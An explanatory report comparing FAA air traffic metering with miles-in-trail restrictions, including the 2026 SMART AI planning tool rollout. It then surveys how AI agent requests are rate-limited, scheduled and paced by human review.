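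### Speed advisories at Phoenix and Denver

Lascara and colleagues evaluated two later additions to TBFM: metering points farther from the airport, and suggested speeds for controllers to assign. Phoenix began using them for some arrivals in September 2014. The researchers looked at four measures:

- how often controllers vectored aircraft before the descent
- how often aircraft stayed on their published arrival route
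- how close aircraft came to their scheduled crossing times
- how much flight times varied

Controllers had not metered these Phoenix arrivals before, so this study comes closer than the Fort Worth trial to comparing metering with earlier traffic management. But the researchers do not report how many mileage restrictions were in force before or after the change.

The table shows the share of Phoenix flights that controllers vectored between the first freeze horizon and the metering point that followed it.

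| Period | Before | After, all flights | After, no advisories in use | After, advisories in use | Controller accepted an advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hours | 13.8% | 13.3% | 14.1% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Busy peak hours | 18.4% | 17.9% | 21.8% | 14.6% | 11.0% |
| Busy peak hours, except in summer | 15.3% | 14.8% | 16.3% | 13.7% | 10.6% |

Overall, vectoring fell by only half a percentage point. The differences between flights with and without advisories after the change are larger but harder to interpret, because facilities chose when to use the advisories. In busy peak hours, the difference is 7.2 points with summer included and 2.6 points without it. Thunderstorms increase vectoring in summer, so a likely explanation is that facilities used the advisories less during storms.

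Flights for which a controller accepted a suggested speed are an even more selective group, because most aircraft that needed a large delay would have ended up in the other columns. An acceptance also shows only that the controller pressed a button. The researchers would have needed audio recordings to confirm that the pilot received the instruction.

The results for staying on the arrival route are mixed. On one Phoenix route in medium traffic, 86.4% of flights stayed on the route before the change and 84.3% after it, although the share was 87.2% while advisories were in use. In the heaviest traffic, the share was lower than before even with advisories in use (89.1% against 91.6%). Lascara and colleagues caution that controllers often give aircraft shortcuts on this route, which save time but count as leaving it. On a second Phoenix route, the share also fell overall, possibly because the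 earlier data included no summer months.

Denver did better, and the share rose at every traffic level. In the heaviest traffic, it rose from 57.0% to 63.4%, and it was about 70% for flights with an accepted speed, though there were only 47 of those.

Accuracy also improved but remained well short of what terminal controllers need. Denver already used metering, and before the new tools, 53.9% of its flights crossed the meter fix within 30 seconds of their scheduled time. Among flights with an accepted speed, the share was 58.8%, still far below the target of 95%. If the errors follow a bell curve around the scheduled time, 58.8% implies a standard deviation of about 37 seconds, more than twice the target of 15.

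At Phoenix, when controllers accepted an available speed, 80.1% of flights crossed the upstream metering point within 30 seconds of their scheduled time, compared with 57.5% when controllers did not accept one. These figures can't be compared with earlier ones because controllers previously had no scheduled times to meet. Flight times also varied less when metering was in use, which could eventually let airlines plan shorter trips, but the researchers did not estimate how much shorter.

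Inconsistent use limited the data throughout. After the change, TBFM advisories were in use for only a third of the Phoenix flights in the vectoring analysis, and controllers accepted one for about 8%. Neither airport used the full design. Phoenix had no speed advisories for the meter fix itself, and Denver had no metering points farther out. The modest results could mean that the tools don't help much, or that facilities had not yet used them enough to show whether they do.

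### What the FAA forecast

According to Aviation Today, when the FAA began replacing TMA with TBFM in 2013, it predicted that airborne delay would fall by 2% for metered flights when airports were above 70% of capacity. It also predicted that ground delay would fall by 5% for metered flights subject to miles-in-trail restrictions when their destinations were busy.

These are predictions about improving a metering system that already existed. Steve Lee, who represented the controllers' union on TBFM, told the magazine that the new system mostly replaced old hardware and had not fundamentally changed what TMA did. The financial forecast partly reflects this. Through 2022, the FAA expected to save airlines $88 million in operating costs and passengers $76 million worth of time, and to avoid $85 million in costs of its own.

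No later study appears to have tested either percentage. Howell and Dean measured fuel and time lost in level flight, and Lascara and colleagues measured vectoring, accuracy and flight times, but neither measured the delays in the forecast. Testing the percentages would be hard because if a flight loses ten minutes in the air, a 2% reduction is 12 seconds, which ordinary day-to-day differences in weather could easily hide.

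Metering can also save money without reducing delay, by moving the delay to where it costs less. In *Redistribution of Necessary Delay in the US National Airspace System*, FAA analysts Ramadani, Durbin and colleagues estimated how much could still be gained this way. They grouped flights that followed similar paths to the same runways, and took the distance flown by the most direct 15% as the best achievable. They counted any extra distance as delay that aircraft might absorb more cheaply at higher altitude.

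In 2018, about 11% of arrivals at 41 major airports could have saved fuel, with average savings of 40 to 245 kilograms per flight. Controllers could have achieved most of this by slowing aircraft, and only 3% of flights would have needed a longer route or a later takeoff. These estimates exclude periods with thunderstorms. They describe savings that metering had not yet delivered several years after the FAA began installing TBFM.

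Ramadani and colleagues name Atlanta as one of the most successful users of metering because aircraft there fly much the same paths in heavy traffic as in medium traffic. But in Howell and Dean's data, the fuel that Atlanta arrivals could have saved in descent rose by about 11% between 2010 and 2015. The two studies cover different years, and one measures the path over the ground while the other measures the descent. Still, an airport can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a single measure is a poor guide to whether metering works.

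### What auditors found

*FAA Has Not Effectively Deployed Controller Automation Tools*, an audit report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, concluded that the FAA had deployed its metering system, TBFM, but had "not effectively implemented" it, and that the system was not adequately meeting controllers' needs. The FAA had also failed to deploy a key tool for extending TBFM's benefits to the airspace near airports. Lascara and colleagues similarly found that facilities at Phoenix and Denver had the tools but used them only some of the time.

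According to AVweb's *What Happened?*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported repeated delays to TBFM and related systems. Those delays would have reduced the savings the FAA could achieve by 2022, even if its estimates for each flight were right.

Broader audits cover NextGen, the modernization program that includes TBFM. According to FLYING's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push*, the Inspector General's 2025 review found that NextGen had delivered only 16% of its expected benefits. Since 2006, the same office has issued 50 reports on NextGen and related programs, with more than 200 recommendations (AIN, 2025). The FAA is more positive, estimating on its web page *Performance Reporting and Benefits* that the NextGen programs already in place will produce $37 billion in benefits by 2040.

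The 16% and the $37 billion are weak evidence about metering because they also reflect satellite navigation, digital messages to pilots and the many other changes in NextGen. A more specific result may come from the Northeast Corridor, the crowded airspace between Boston and Washington. The FAA's *NAC Meeting Presentation* (2024), prepared for an advisory committee on NextGen, lists a joint analysis of the second phase of changes there as still in progress in March 2024, and notes that the FAA had adjusted its plans for metering in the corridor. No evaluation from 2020 to 2026 appears to give a measured figure for the delay metering has saved.

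## How far has the FAA moved to metering, and why do mileage restrictions remain?

The FAA has had metering software in every center in the contiguous United States since 2008, and its rules now give metering priority over miles-in-trail restrictions. But facilities have been slow to rely on it. With enough money and attention, the FAA could remove some of the obstacles, such as poor training and mismatched settings. Others are harder to remove because a metering schedule depends on predictions, which storms and late departures make inaccurate, while a miles-in-trail restriction can still work when the predictions are wrong.

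### From an optional tool to a preferred one

The FAA installed TMA in all 20 centers in the contiguous states between 1996 and 2008, according to a 2015 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG). The FAA intended TMA for airports short of capacity and let facilities choose whether to use it. Between 2010 and 2013, it upgraded the same 20 centers to TBFM and installed parts of the system in 30 terminal facilities and 37 towers. By then, the FAA had spent more than 15 years and, by the auditors' count, over $675 million testing and deploying such tools.

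The old problem persisted after the upgrade because the FAA still had no standard procedures and no clear guidance on when to meter. At three of the facilities the auditors visited, TBFM was running but nobody had the job of managing it. An internal FAA study in 2014 listed 45 needed improvements. Avionics Today's *FAA to Publish National TBFM Policy in December* (2015) reported that the FAA had planned to publish a national policy in June 2015 but moved the date to December.

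When arrivals or departures are subject to a traffic management measure, the FAA's current order requires facilities to use TBFM "to the maximum extent feasible in preference to miles-in-trail initiatives". If the facility in charge of metering can't use TBFM, it must notify the Command Center, justify the decision and log it. A neighboring facility that supports the metering must also justify and log such a decision, but it notifies the facility in charge instead. The FAA's *Section 6. Trajectory-Based Operations (TBO)* also directs traffic managers to prioritize a set of objectives that includes time-based management.

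Facilities still have a good deal of discretion, because the order does not define "feasible" and sets no limit on how often a facility can report that it was unable to meter. The rule may work mainly by making mileage restrictions more trouble to order, in addition to the approvals that larger ones already need. The Command Center could also use the logs to see which facilities rarely meter and why, though the FAA does not appear to have published such an analysis.

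The FAA has also added to TBFM since 2013. Its *4th TBO Industry Day* (2022), a briefing for airlines and other companies, gives the status of the main additions.

| Addition | What it does | Status in September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| En Route Departure Capability | Finds takeoff times that fit a miles-in-trail restriction | Available nationwide |
| Extended metering | Adds metering points far from the airport | In use for Denver and Los Angeles, among others; planned for Philadelphia and Newark in 2024 |
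| Integrated Departure/Arrival Capability | Lets towers request takeoff times electronically | In use in several regions; planned for all centers in 2023 |
| Terminal metering | Gives controllers near the airport scheduled times too | On hold in both regions where the FAA had planned it |

The FAA warned that budget limits would slow the work and that every date could change.

There appears to be no recent public count of how many airports meter routinely. The best older figure comes from Howell and Dean, who found that at least 12 of their 29 airports applied significant metering to arrivals in at least half of 2015. In *Integrated Demand Management*, a NASA paper about an August 2016 experiment, Yoo, Brasil and colleagues still described miles-in-trail spacing as "more commonly practiced" than metering.

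The FAA has better data than this. By 2022 it had built a tool that tracks how many days a week restrictions are in force at selected airports, how long they last and how many miles they require. The tool also multiplies miles by hours, the measure that fell 24% at Los Angeles after TMA was introduced. The FAA designed the tool partly to show whether metering is replacing older measures such as mileage restrictions, but the results do not appear to be public.

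### The case for keeping mileage restrictions

A miles-in-trail restriction requires little coordination or technology. Two traffic managers can agree on ten miles in a phone call, and the controller who has to provide the gap receives only that number and can measure the distance on a radar display. The two facilities don't need compatible software, and neither has to predict when an aircraft will reach the constraint point.

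A restriction also tolerates some errors that would disrupt a schedule. Suppose a stream of jets has 200 nautical miles to fly at 450 knots, and an unexpected headwind cuts their ground speed to 400. Every jet reaches the constraint point three minutes and 20 seconds late. But jets that were 20 miles apart are still 20 miles apart, so the controller has nothing to correct.

Under metering, all those jets are behind schedule, which causes the most trouble where streams merge. A stream from the opposite direction has the same wind behind it, flies at 500 knots and arrives two minutes and 40 seconds early. A jet in that stream that was due two minutes after a jet in the first stream would arrive four minutes before it. TBFM would detect the change from radar and update its predictions, but controllers would then have to delay some aircraft more than planned or accept a new order. A mileage restriction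 would not have coordinated the two streams, so controllers at the merge would have to make some adjustments to fit them together under either method.

Some problems are also too simple to justify metering. If a single stream of traffic is steady, a well-chosen mileage restriction works about as well as a schedule. Configuring TBFM and keeping staff in practice may not be worth the effort at an airport that is crowded for only an hour a day. Howell and Dean list low demand among the reasons facilities used TBFM inconsistently, and they also mention that an overly rigid schedule could make things worse.

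These advantages help a traffic manager apply a restriction, but not choose the right number of miles. That choice requires a traffic forecast, and a poor choice causes the unnecessary delay described earlier. The strongest argument for mileage restrictions is that they are a dependable fallback, which doesn't establish that they should be the normal method.

### Storms and changing routes

Staff at the facilities the auditors visited said weather was a key factor in whether they used TBFM. In bad weather, they turned metering off or ignored its times because the times were inaccurate. TBFM bases its predictions partly on the flight plan, so a detour around a storm can make them badly wrong. At 450 knots, a 45-mile detour adds six minutes. If aircraft are scheduled to cross the constraint point every two minutes, the detoured aircraft arrives three places late.

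The FAA planned two additions to deal with this. Path Stretch would have helped controllers choose course changes that met the scheduled time. Metering During Reroute Operations would have added reference points so that metering could continue while aircraft flew around a storm. The FAA intended to introduce both between 2017 and 2020, but by the time of the audit it had delayed them indefinitely, citing its budget. Money may not have been the main problem, because MITRE had concluded in 2014 that neither was technically mature. The controllers' union representative for TBFM agreed that Metering During Reroute Operations wasn't mature, though he also thought controllers needed it. The FAA's 2022 list of TBFM capabilities in operation or development includes neither addition.

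Among the obstacles to metering, its unreliability in storms is the best reason to keep mileage restrictions. Metering is least dependable when storms are reducing capacity and traffic most needs control. Mileage restrictions are also harder to use in storms, because traffic managers must choose new spacings as the weather moves, but they can do that without waiting for software to predict each aircraft's new route.

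### Configuration, training and neighboring centers

TBFM needs a detailed description of local routes and airspace, which each facility must set up and maintain. In 2015, DOT OIG found that the FAA gave facilities little guidance on this and did not test whether their changes worked. Oakland Center had struggled to configure its system for San Francisco arrivals, and the FAA had not found a solution despite several requests for help. Settings also differed between centers, so Oakland could not rely on the centers at Los Angeles, Salt Lake City and Seattle to help manage its arrivals.

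Training was also poor. For more than 15 years, the FAA had no national course on metering, and staff learned by watching colleagues or taught themselves. In 2015, the FAA introduced a 90-minute online course for controllers and a seven-day course for traffic managers. It did not expect to finish training the traffic managers until December 2017.

Metering across several centers works only if all of them take part. Managers at three of the seven centers in the audit were concerned that it was not working well, and part of the reason was that the FAA had not set up agreements between the facilities. The audit describes one facility where a 2007 safety document had warned of excessive workload from missing agreements and training. Traffic there later became more complex to manage, which may have contributed to a 2010 event in which a collision-avoidance system alerted a pilot to take action.

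Even a neighbor that complies can upset the schedule. Yoo and colleagues explain that a flight from outside TBFM's range can leave up to five minutes before or after its assigned departure time and still count as on time, but a five-minute difference is enough for it to miss its place in the schedule. They also report that predicted arrival times are much less accurate for aircraft more than about 200 nautical miles away.

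A miles-in-trail restriction also depends on the upstream center's cooperation, and the earlier compliance studies suggest that about 15% of gaps were too small. But the upstream center needs to know only one number, and the center that asked for the spacing can check each gap as aircraft cross the boundary.

The FAA can fix most of these problems, so they explain why metering spread slowly but don't justify keeping mileage restrictions permanently. By 2022, the FAA had linked TBFM systems so that Oakland Center could schedule departures directly into Los Angeles Center's system, and it planned for Oakland to help meter Los Angeles arrivals from farther out. In September of that year, it also trained Oakland staff to meter traffic bound for Las Vegas. Unpredictable departures will probably remain a problem however well the FAA configures the software.

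### What controllers think of metering

Controllers at six of the seven centers in the audit said TBFM increased their workload. They described the countdown of remaining delay as erratic, and many were reluctant to rely on it. They also said that working with it meant more calls to pilots. Suppose the countdown shows three minutes and the controller turns a jet off its route to use up that time. If a new prediction cuts the delay to one minute, the controller has to call the pilot again and turn the jet back early.

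They also complained about having to use both methods at once. Most facilities metered only in peak periods, so a controller could be delivering aircraft to one facility by time and to others by distance. In two reports to a confidential safety program, controllers said that switching from distance to time as traffic grew had made the traffic more complex to manage. The reports described distraction and a loss of separation between aircraft.

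That complaint is a better argument for using one method consistently than for choosing either one. If metering replaced the remaining mileage restrictions, controllers would no longer have to switch between the two, but the same would be true if the FAA stopped using metering.

At four of the seven terminal facilities in the audit, controllers complained that aircraft on the newer continuous-descent routes were too close together as they approached the runway. They blamed centers that used TBFM for leaving too little space. The controllers then had to turn aircraft off those routes, which lost some of the fuel savings. The FAA replied that centers and terminal facilities needed to coordinate TBFM's settings better. A terminal metering tool should also help, but the FAA had already failed to deploy two similar tools. The union's representative warned that controllers might be slow to accept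 the new tool, which was on hold in 2022.

It is hard to tell how widespread these views were. The auditors chose facilities partly for their new or unusual TBFM operations, where problems may be more common. They also found 54 safety reports about TMA or TBFM from 2012 and 2013, but controllers file these voluntarily, so the number is a poor measure of how often problems occur. No comparable survey of controllers appears to have followed.

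Controllers don't seem to object to metering in principle. At Fort Worth in 1996, they asked to keep TMA after the trial. Their union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, presented the 2022 update on metering with the FAA and had a representative on the TBFM operations team. Most complaints in the audit were about unreliable times, poor training and inconsistent use, all of which a better-supported system could address.

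### When the delay is too large to absorb in the air

Metering can also run out of airspace in which to delay aircraft. Suppose an airport can land 40 aircraft an hour and 48 an hour are on their way. The delay per aircraft then grows by 12 minutes every hour. If the sectors can absorb five minutes per aircraft, they reach their limit after 25 minutes. After two hours, an arriving aircraft has to be delayed by 24 minutes.

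At that point, traffic managers have to hold flights at their departure airports or put aircraft in holding patterns. A mileage restriction can't add landing capacity either, but passbacks can move some of the delay to centers that the metering system doesn't cover.

Yoo and colleagues tested a different remedy in a simulation of Newark arrivals in clear weather, with people acting as controllers and traffic managers. A planning program assigned takeoff times to flights from both near and far to keep the number of aircraft reaching the metered area manageable, and TBFM then handled the exact timing. They set out to compare this with current operations based on miles-in-trail spacing. The combination met the target landing rate and noticeably reduced the long, unexpected ground delays that flights from nearby airports often suffer. Because the simulation changed departure planning as well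 as metering, it does not show how metering alone would compare with mileage restrictions. But it suggests that when there is more delay than the sectors can absorb, it is better to limit demand earlier.

### Using metering software to meet a mileage restriction

The two methods also work together. While a miles-in-trail restriction is in force, TBFM's En Route Departure Capability (EDC) calculates when a flight can leave so that it arrives in a large enough gap.

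Suppose a restriction requires 20 miles between aircraft crossing a fix at 480 knots, a spacing of two and a half minutes. Aircraft already in the air will cross at 10:27, 10:30 and 10:36. A flight on the ground is ready to leave at 10:04 and needs 25 minutes to reach the fix. If it left at once, it would cross at 10:29, too close to the aircraft before and after it. The earliest it can cross with enough space is 10:32:30, so EDC would give it a takeoff time of 10:07:30. The flight waits three and a half minutes on the ground, and nobody has to turn it off its route to fit it in.

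EDC is especially useful when several centers send departures to the same airport. In 2022, four centers (Indianapolis, Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami) had separate systems for scheduling departures to O'Hare, so two centers could give the same gap to two flights. The FAA was building a single system in which each center could see the others' departures.

The FAA was also developing EDC for flights to Scottsdale, Arizona, as a halfway step. Traffic managers would schedule departures to points along the way, but controllers would not see metering times on their screens. This spares controllers some of the work they complained about, because they don't have to deliver airborne aircraft to a scheduled time. But it also means nobody corrects a flight that leaves late or meets an unexpected wind.

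When EDC schedules departures to meet a miles-in-trail restriction, the restriction's main weakness remains. If the traffic manager ordered 20 miles when 15 would have been enough, EDC still fits departures into 20-mile gaps, and flights are delayed more than necessary.

### SMART and the new flow-management system

In June 2026, Air Space Intelligence, a software startup, won a 12-year contract worth about $875 million to build two systems for the FAA. The first, Flow Management Data and Services, will be the technical backbone of the Command Center, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* says it will replace the Traffic Flow Management System. Traffic managers use the older system for national planning, often before flights take off, while TBFM schedules aircraft closer to a constraint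 point.

The second system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), is an AI-based planning tool that runs inside the first. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity. The FAA started using it in a limited way on September 21, 2026, for flights at the three main Washington-area airports. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the FAA expects SMART to help staff plan hours, days or weeks ahead.

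SMART's suggestions go through several people before they affect a flight. FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the Command Center, which passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace. Local managers then decide whether to act on them, according to Pope (2026) in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

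SMART suggests changes to routes and schedules before congestion builds up. TBFM still assigns the crossing times, so SMART is not a metering system, but it could make metering easier. In the example above, 48 aircraft were due in one hour at an airport that could land 40. If SMART helped planners move eight of them to another hour with spare capacity, and traffic was evenly spaced, TBFM would have almost no delay left to assign.

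On November 10, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route centers, including those outside the contiguous states. It said the tool had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The time savings total about 30 hours, and the reroutes averaged fewer than four a day. The published figures don't show how the FAA calculated the savings or whether the reroutes delayed other flights.

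The expansion came only 50 days after the launch, although *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) refers to a planned 90-day evaluation. Members of Congress had already asked the FAA to suspend the first phase until it answered questions about safety testing and training. According to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*, 24 House Democrats asked on November 24 for the data behind the decision to expand and criticized what they called a "largely untested system". They wanted a reply by November 30.

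Some of their concerns resemble the problems that held back TBFM. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* quotes an October letter in which lawmakers said some frontline workers had only a few days' notice of SMART and others had none. If that is right, the FAA has again introduced a planning tool before training the people meant to use it. The consequences may be smaller this time, because a facility can ignore a SMART recommendation without disrupting a schedule its neighbors are following.

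The FAA does not appear to have announced any change to TBFM under the new contract. According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, the agency says SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, which suggests that SMART does not currently set or adjust metering times. That could change as the FAA replaces more of its software. In November 2026, the Department of Transportation asked Congress for more than $50 billion, including $10.1 billion for projects that include flow-management technology and a common automation platform. FedScoop's *FAA details $50B request as lawmaker pushback grows* describes the request but does not mention TBFM.

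## How are the actions of AI agents paced today?

AI companies limit how many requests agents can make, how much text they can process and how much they can spend, and most of these limits don't depend on how busy the service is. Researchers have built limits that adjust to load and schedulers that predict it, and in some tests these more than halved the time agents took to finish. These systems protect computers, but when people's time to check the work is the scarce resource, the main limit on agents is the need for human approval. At the company with the best published data, more code went through without human review as the volume grew.

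### What the limits protect

A throttle on agents can protect a computing service, the people who check the agents' work, or outside systems that the agents affect.

An agent usually sends a new request to a large language model at each step of a task. Agents that use the same model share its processors and memory, so too many requests at once slow them all down. The people who check the results can also fall behind, because an agent can write code much faster than a colleague can read it.

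Outside systems include the websites an agent visits and the files it changes. A throttle can keep agents from flooding a website and give people time to notice a mistake. Suppose an agent is deleting the wrong files and somebody notices after ten minutes. The agent will have deleted 600 files at a rate of one a second, but only ten at one a minute.

A throttle that protects one of these may do little for the others. For example, an agent could make one request to the model, receive a short program, and run it to change 10,000 customer records. A limit on model requests would not slow those changes.

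The table sorts the main throttles by how much information they use about the resource they protect, starting with the least.

| Throttle | What determines whether an action goes ahead | Information about the protected resource |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on total steps, text or spending | The running total so far | None |
| Requests or text per minute | The user's own recent activity | None |
| Fixed cap on simultaneous agents | How many agents are active | The number of agents using it |
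| Adaptive limit | Measured delays, errors or memory use | Its current load |
| Predictive scheduler | An estimate of the work each agent still needs | Its current load and expected demand |

Approval and a complete stop don't fit on this scale, because they depend mainly on what an agent is doing. A person who approves each action can reject a harmful one even when nothing is overloaded.

### Limits on requests, text and money

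*Rate limits*, published by the AI company Anthropic, sets a maximum number of requests per minute that an organization can make to each Claude model, and separate maximums for input and output tokens, which are short pieces of text. For Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest of three standard tiers allows 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute.

Agents are likely to reach the token limit first, because they usually send the history of the task with each request. If each request contains 50,000 tokens, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows only 40 requests a minute. For most models, however, Anthropic doesn't count text that its servers have recently processed and stored. If 80% of the input is stored, the same limit allows 10 million tokens a minute.

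A separate "ramp limit" restricts how fast usage can grow. It equals the organization's highest recent usage per minute plus a fixed step. If the recent peak was 500,000 tokens a minute and the step is 100,000, the organization can use up to 600,000 in the next minute. The limit protects the servers from sudden surges, but it doesn't account for their current load.

Anthropic also caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the tier. An organization that reaches its cap can't use the service until the next month unless it gets a higher limit. The cap doesn't spread the work over the month. If input costs $5 per million tokens, an organization that used its full 2 million input tokens a minute would spend $10 a minute on input and reach a $500 cap in 50 minutes.

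Limits on steps have the same weakness. A developer might end every task after 50 steps, which would stop an agent stuck in a loop. But 100 agents could take all 5,000 of their steps in the same few minutes.

A limit on how often users can start agents also doesn't limit how many are running at once. Anthropic allows 300 calls a minute to create agents, sessions and similar items on its agent-hosting service. If each call started a two-hour session, 36,000 sessions could be running at the same time.

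### How a token bucket works

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a method called a token bucket. The "tokens" in the name are permits to act, not pieces of text. The method has two settings, the bucket's capacity *B* and its refill rate *r*, and works as follows:

1. The bucket starts with *B* permits.
2. Each action uses one permit. If the bucket is empty, the action has to wait or the service refuses it.
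3. New permits arrive at the rate *r*. Once the bucket holds *B* permits, any more are lost.

At the start of any period of length *T*, the bucket holds at most *B* permits, and at most *rT* more arrive during it. Since every action uses a permit:

actions in time *T* ≤ *B* + *rT*

With a capacity of ten permits and a refill rate of one a second, at most 70 actions can pass in a minute and 3,610 in an hour. The capacity mainly affects short bursts, while the refill rate determines the long-run average. To limit text instead of requests, the service can require one permit for each piece of text.

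This limit stays the same whatever is happening at the resource it protects. Suppose 100 agents each send a request at the same moment, and requests wait when the bucket is empty. Ten go through at once and the rest follow one a second, so the last waits 90 seconds. If the server could have handled five requests a second, it would have finished all 100 in 20 seconds, so most of that wait was unnecessary.

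If a fault slows the server to one request every two seconds, the bucket lets through 70 requests in the first minute and the server finishes 30, leaving 40 in a queue. A token bucket, like a miles-in-trail restriction, can be too tight at one time and too loose at another on the same day.

Customers' limits also add up. If 1,000 customers each have the bucket described above, together they can send 70,000 requests in a minute. A provider could set every limit low enough for its servers to handle this worst case, but much of their capacity would then sit idle on a normal day. Otherwise, it has to rely on customers not all being busy at the same time. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums, not guaranteed minimums, which fits the second approach.

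### Adjusting the limit to the current load

When a service refuses a request, the agent has to try again later, and many agents retrying at once can cause another overload. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe running 11 coding agents through one account. Three failed because of connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers say all 11 would have succeeded if started five seconds apart, though they don't report testing this.

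HiveMind is a program that sits between the agents and the model and coordinates their requests. It caps the number of requests in progress and adjusts the cap with a method that computer networks use to avoid congestion. It raises the cap by half a request at a time while responses are fast enough, and halves it if responses become slow or an error occurs. HiveMind also retries failed requests itself, so the agents don't all retry at once.

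The researchers tested HiveMind mainly with simulated agents and a simulated server. In scenarios with ten or more agents, 73% to 100% of the agents failed without HiveMind, and at most 18% failed with it. The researchers also switched off parts of the program in a scenario with 11 agents. Seven agents failed without the central retries, and nine failed with only the cap on.

This suggests that limiting simultaneous requests is not enough if agents can't recover from errors. But the simulated agents stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from, so the test was bound to make retries look important. The paper does not test agents that retry on their own, which would have been a fairer comparison. Small differences between the settings also mean little, since with every feature on, no agents failed in this test but 18% failed in the main results for the same scenario. In the final tests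 with real models on local servers, no agents failed with or without HiveMind. One agent had failed in an earlier run, before the researchers added its error to the list that HiveMind retries.

*CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the number of active agents according to how full the server's memory is. A server stores its calculations on an agent's earlier text so that it doesn't have to repeat them. As agents work, their histories grow and fill the memory. The server then discards the stored calculations of agents that are waiting for a tool, and has to redo them when those agents resume. In one run, this repeated work took 49.1% of the total time.

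CONCUR applies three rules:

- If less than 20% of the memory is in use, it allows two more agents.
- If more than 50% is in use and the server finds less than 20% of the text it needs already stored, it halves the number of agents.
- Otherwise, it leaves the number unchanged.

The second rule requires both signs of trouble because a full memory is fine as long as the server can still reuse what it holds. Halving the number of active agents quickly stops the cycle of discarding and repeating work. Paused agents later resume their tasks where they left off.

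For a batch of 256 agents on eight processors, CONCUR cut the total time from 1,480 seconds to 362. On two processors, the time fell from 2,527 seconds to 846. The researchers report that CONCUR was 1.5 to 2.9 times as fast as fixed caps of 30 to 128 agents on two processors. A low cap left memory unused early on, while a high one let in too many agents for the later stages, when their histories were longer.

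But the results depend heavily on the settings. Lowering the first threshold from 20% to 10% made the eight-processor batch take 2,894 seconds, almost twice as long as with no control. Raising it to 50% was nearly as bad. The headline results for this model are the best results from these tests, so they may somewhat overstate the benefit. With the same settings on a second model, DeepSeek-V3, CONCUR was 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast as no control, which is probably a better guide to what a new user could expect.

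A service can also reduce the work in each request instead of the number of requests. *BeLLMan* (2025) describes a controller that signals an application to request shorter answers when the servers are busy. In a test on summarizing text, the controller cut response times by up to a factor of eight, and the servers handled 19% more requests while using about 25% less energy. Shorter answers can work for summaries, but an agent that writes a program can't always make it shorter.

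### Predicting the work ahead

An adaptive limit reacts after congestion begins. A scheduler can instead estimate how much work each agent needs and decide which requests to serve first. *Scepsy* (2026) divides agent schedulers into those that analyze a task's structure in advance and those that predict its needs from statistics on earlier work.

*Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) predicts an agent's total memory use from its input, using a small model trained on 100 earlier runs of the same type of agent. Total memory use is the amount of memory the agent occupies, added up over time. For an input of *p* tokens and an output of *d* tokens, it is about *pd* + *d*²/2, because the stored text grows with each new token. With an input of 1,000 tokens, doubling the output from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the total from 1.5 million to 4 million.

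Justitia then works out the order in which agents would finish if they shared the server equally, and serves them in that order. Suppose two agents each need the whole server for 100 seconds. If they share it equally, both finish after 200 seconds. If the server handles them one at a time, the first finishes after 100 seconds and the second still finishes after 200. In a real test with two agents, the average finishing time fell from 210 seconds to 166, and neither agent finished later than it would have with equal sharing.

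In a larger test, Justitia cut the average completion time by 57.5% compared with an existing scheduler that shares the server equally. Only 8% of agents finished later, by less than 10% on average. The predictions work partly because each type of agent needs similar resources from one run to the next. The needs of an agent with a new kind of task would be harder to predict.

Many agents also choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one. *HexAGenT* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a scheduler that updates its estimate as a task unfolds. It calculates how long the known part of the task would take on an otherwise empty system, and gives priority to requests from tasks most at risk of falling behind. It also chooses which processors handle each request, since some are faster than others.

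The researchers measured how long each task took as a multiple of the time it would take running alone. The table shows the multiple that 95% of tasks stayed within, for three of the six combinations of model and workload they used to explain the design.

| Workload | Requests served in order of arrival | Whole tasks served in order of arrival | HexAGenT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (Llama model) | 5.85 | 4.50 | 2.50 |
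| Tasks that call outside tools (Qwen model) | 21.11 | 9.64 | 8.39 |
| Mixed tasks (Qwen model) | 11.15 | 10.30 | 3.48 |

For tasks that call outside tools, most of the improvement came from keeping each task's place in the queue, which requires no prediction. Prediction and the choice of processors mattered much more for mixed tasks. A mixed task that would take a minute alone could take more than ten minutes when tasks were served in order of arrival, but about three and a half under HexAGenT. The average improvement in this measure over the strongest existing schedulers was smaller, at 20.1%.

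Schedulers can also work without long-range predictions. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) presents Duru, which measures how much competition has slowed each agent so far and gives priority to those slowed most. It compares the time an agent has spent waiting and running with an estimate of how long the same work would have taken if the agent had run alone. Duru estimates future work only for new agents, and only for the next few processing steps.

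None of these schedulers adds capacity. *Scepsy* notes of several similar systems that reordering requests doesn't help if one overloaded model is delaying everything. The schedulers also need data on how quickly the servers work, which the operator has but an outside user usually doesn't.

### When people have to approve the work

Requiring approval before an agent acts is the simplest way to match its pace to that of the people who check it, because the agent has to wait until somebody is free. Software companies already work this way. A developer submits a proposed change, known as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the product.

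The number of changes to review is likely to grow. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of its agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

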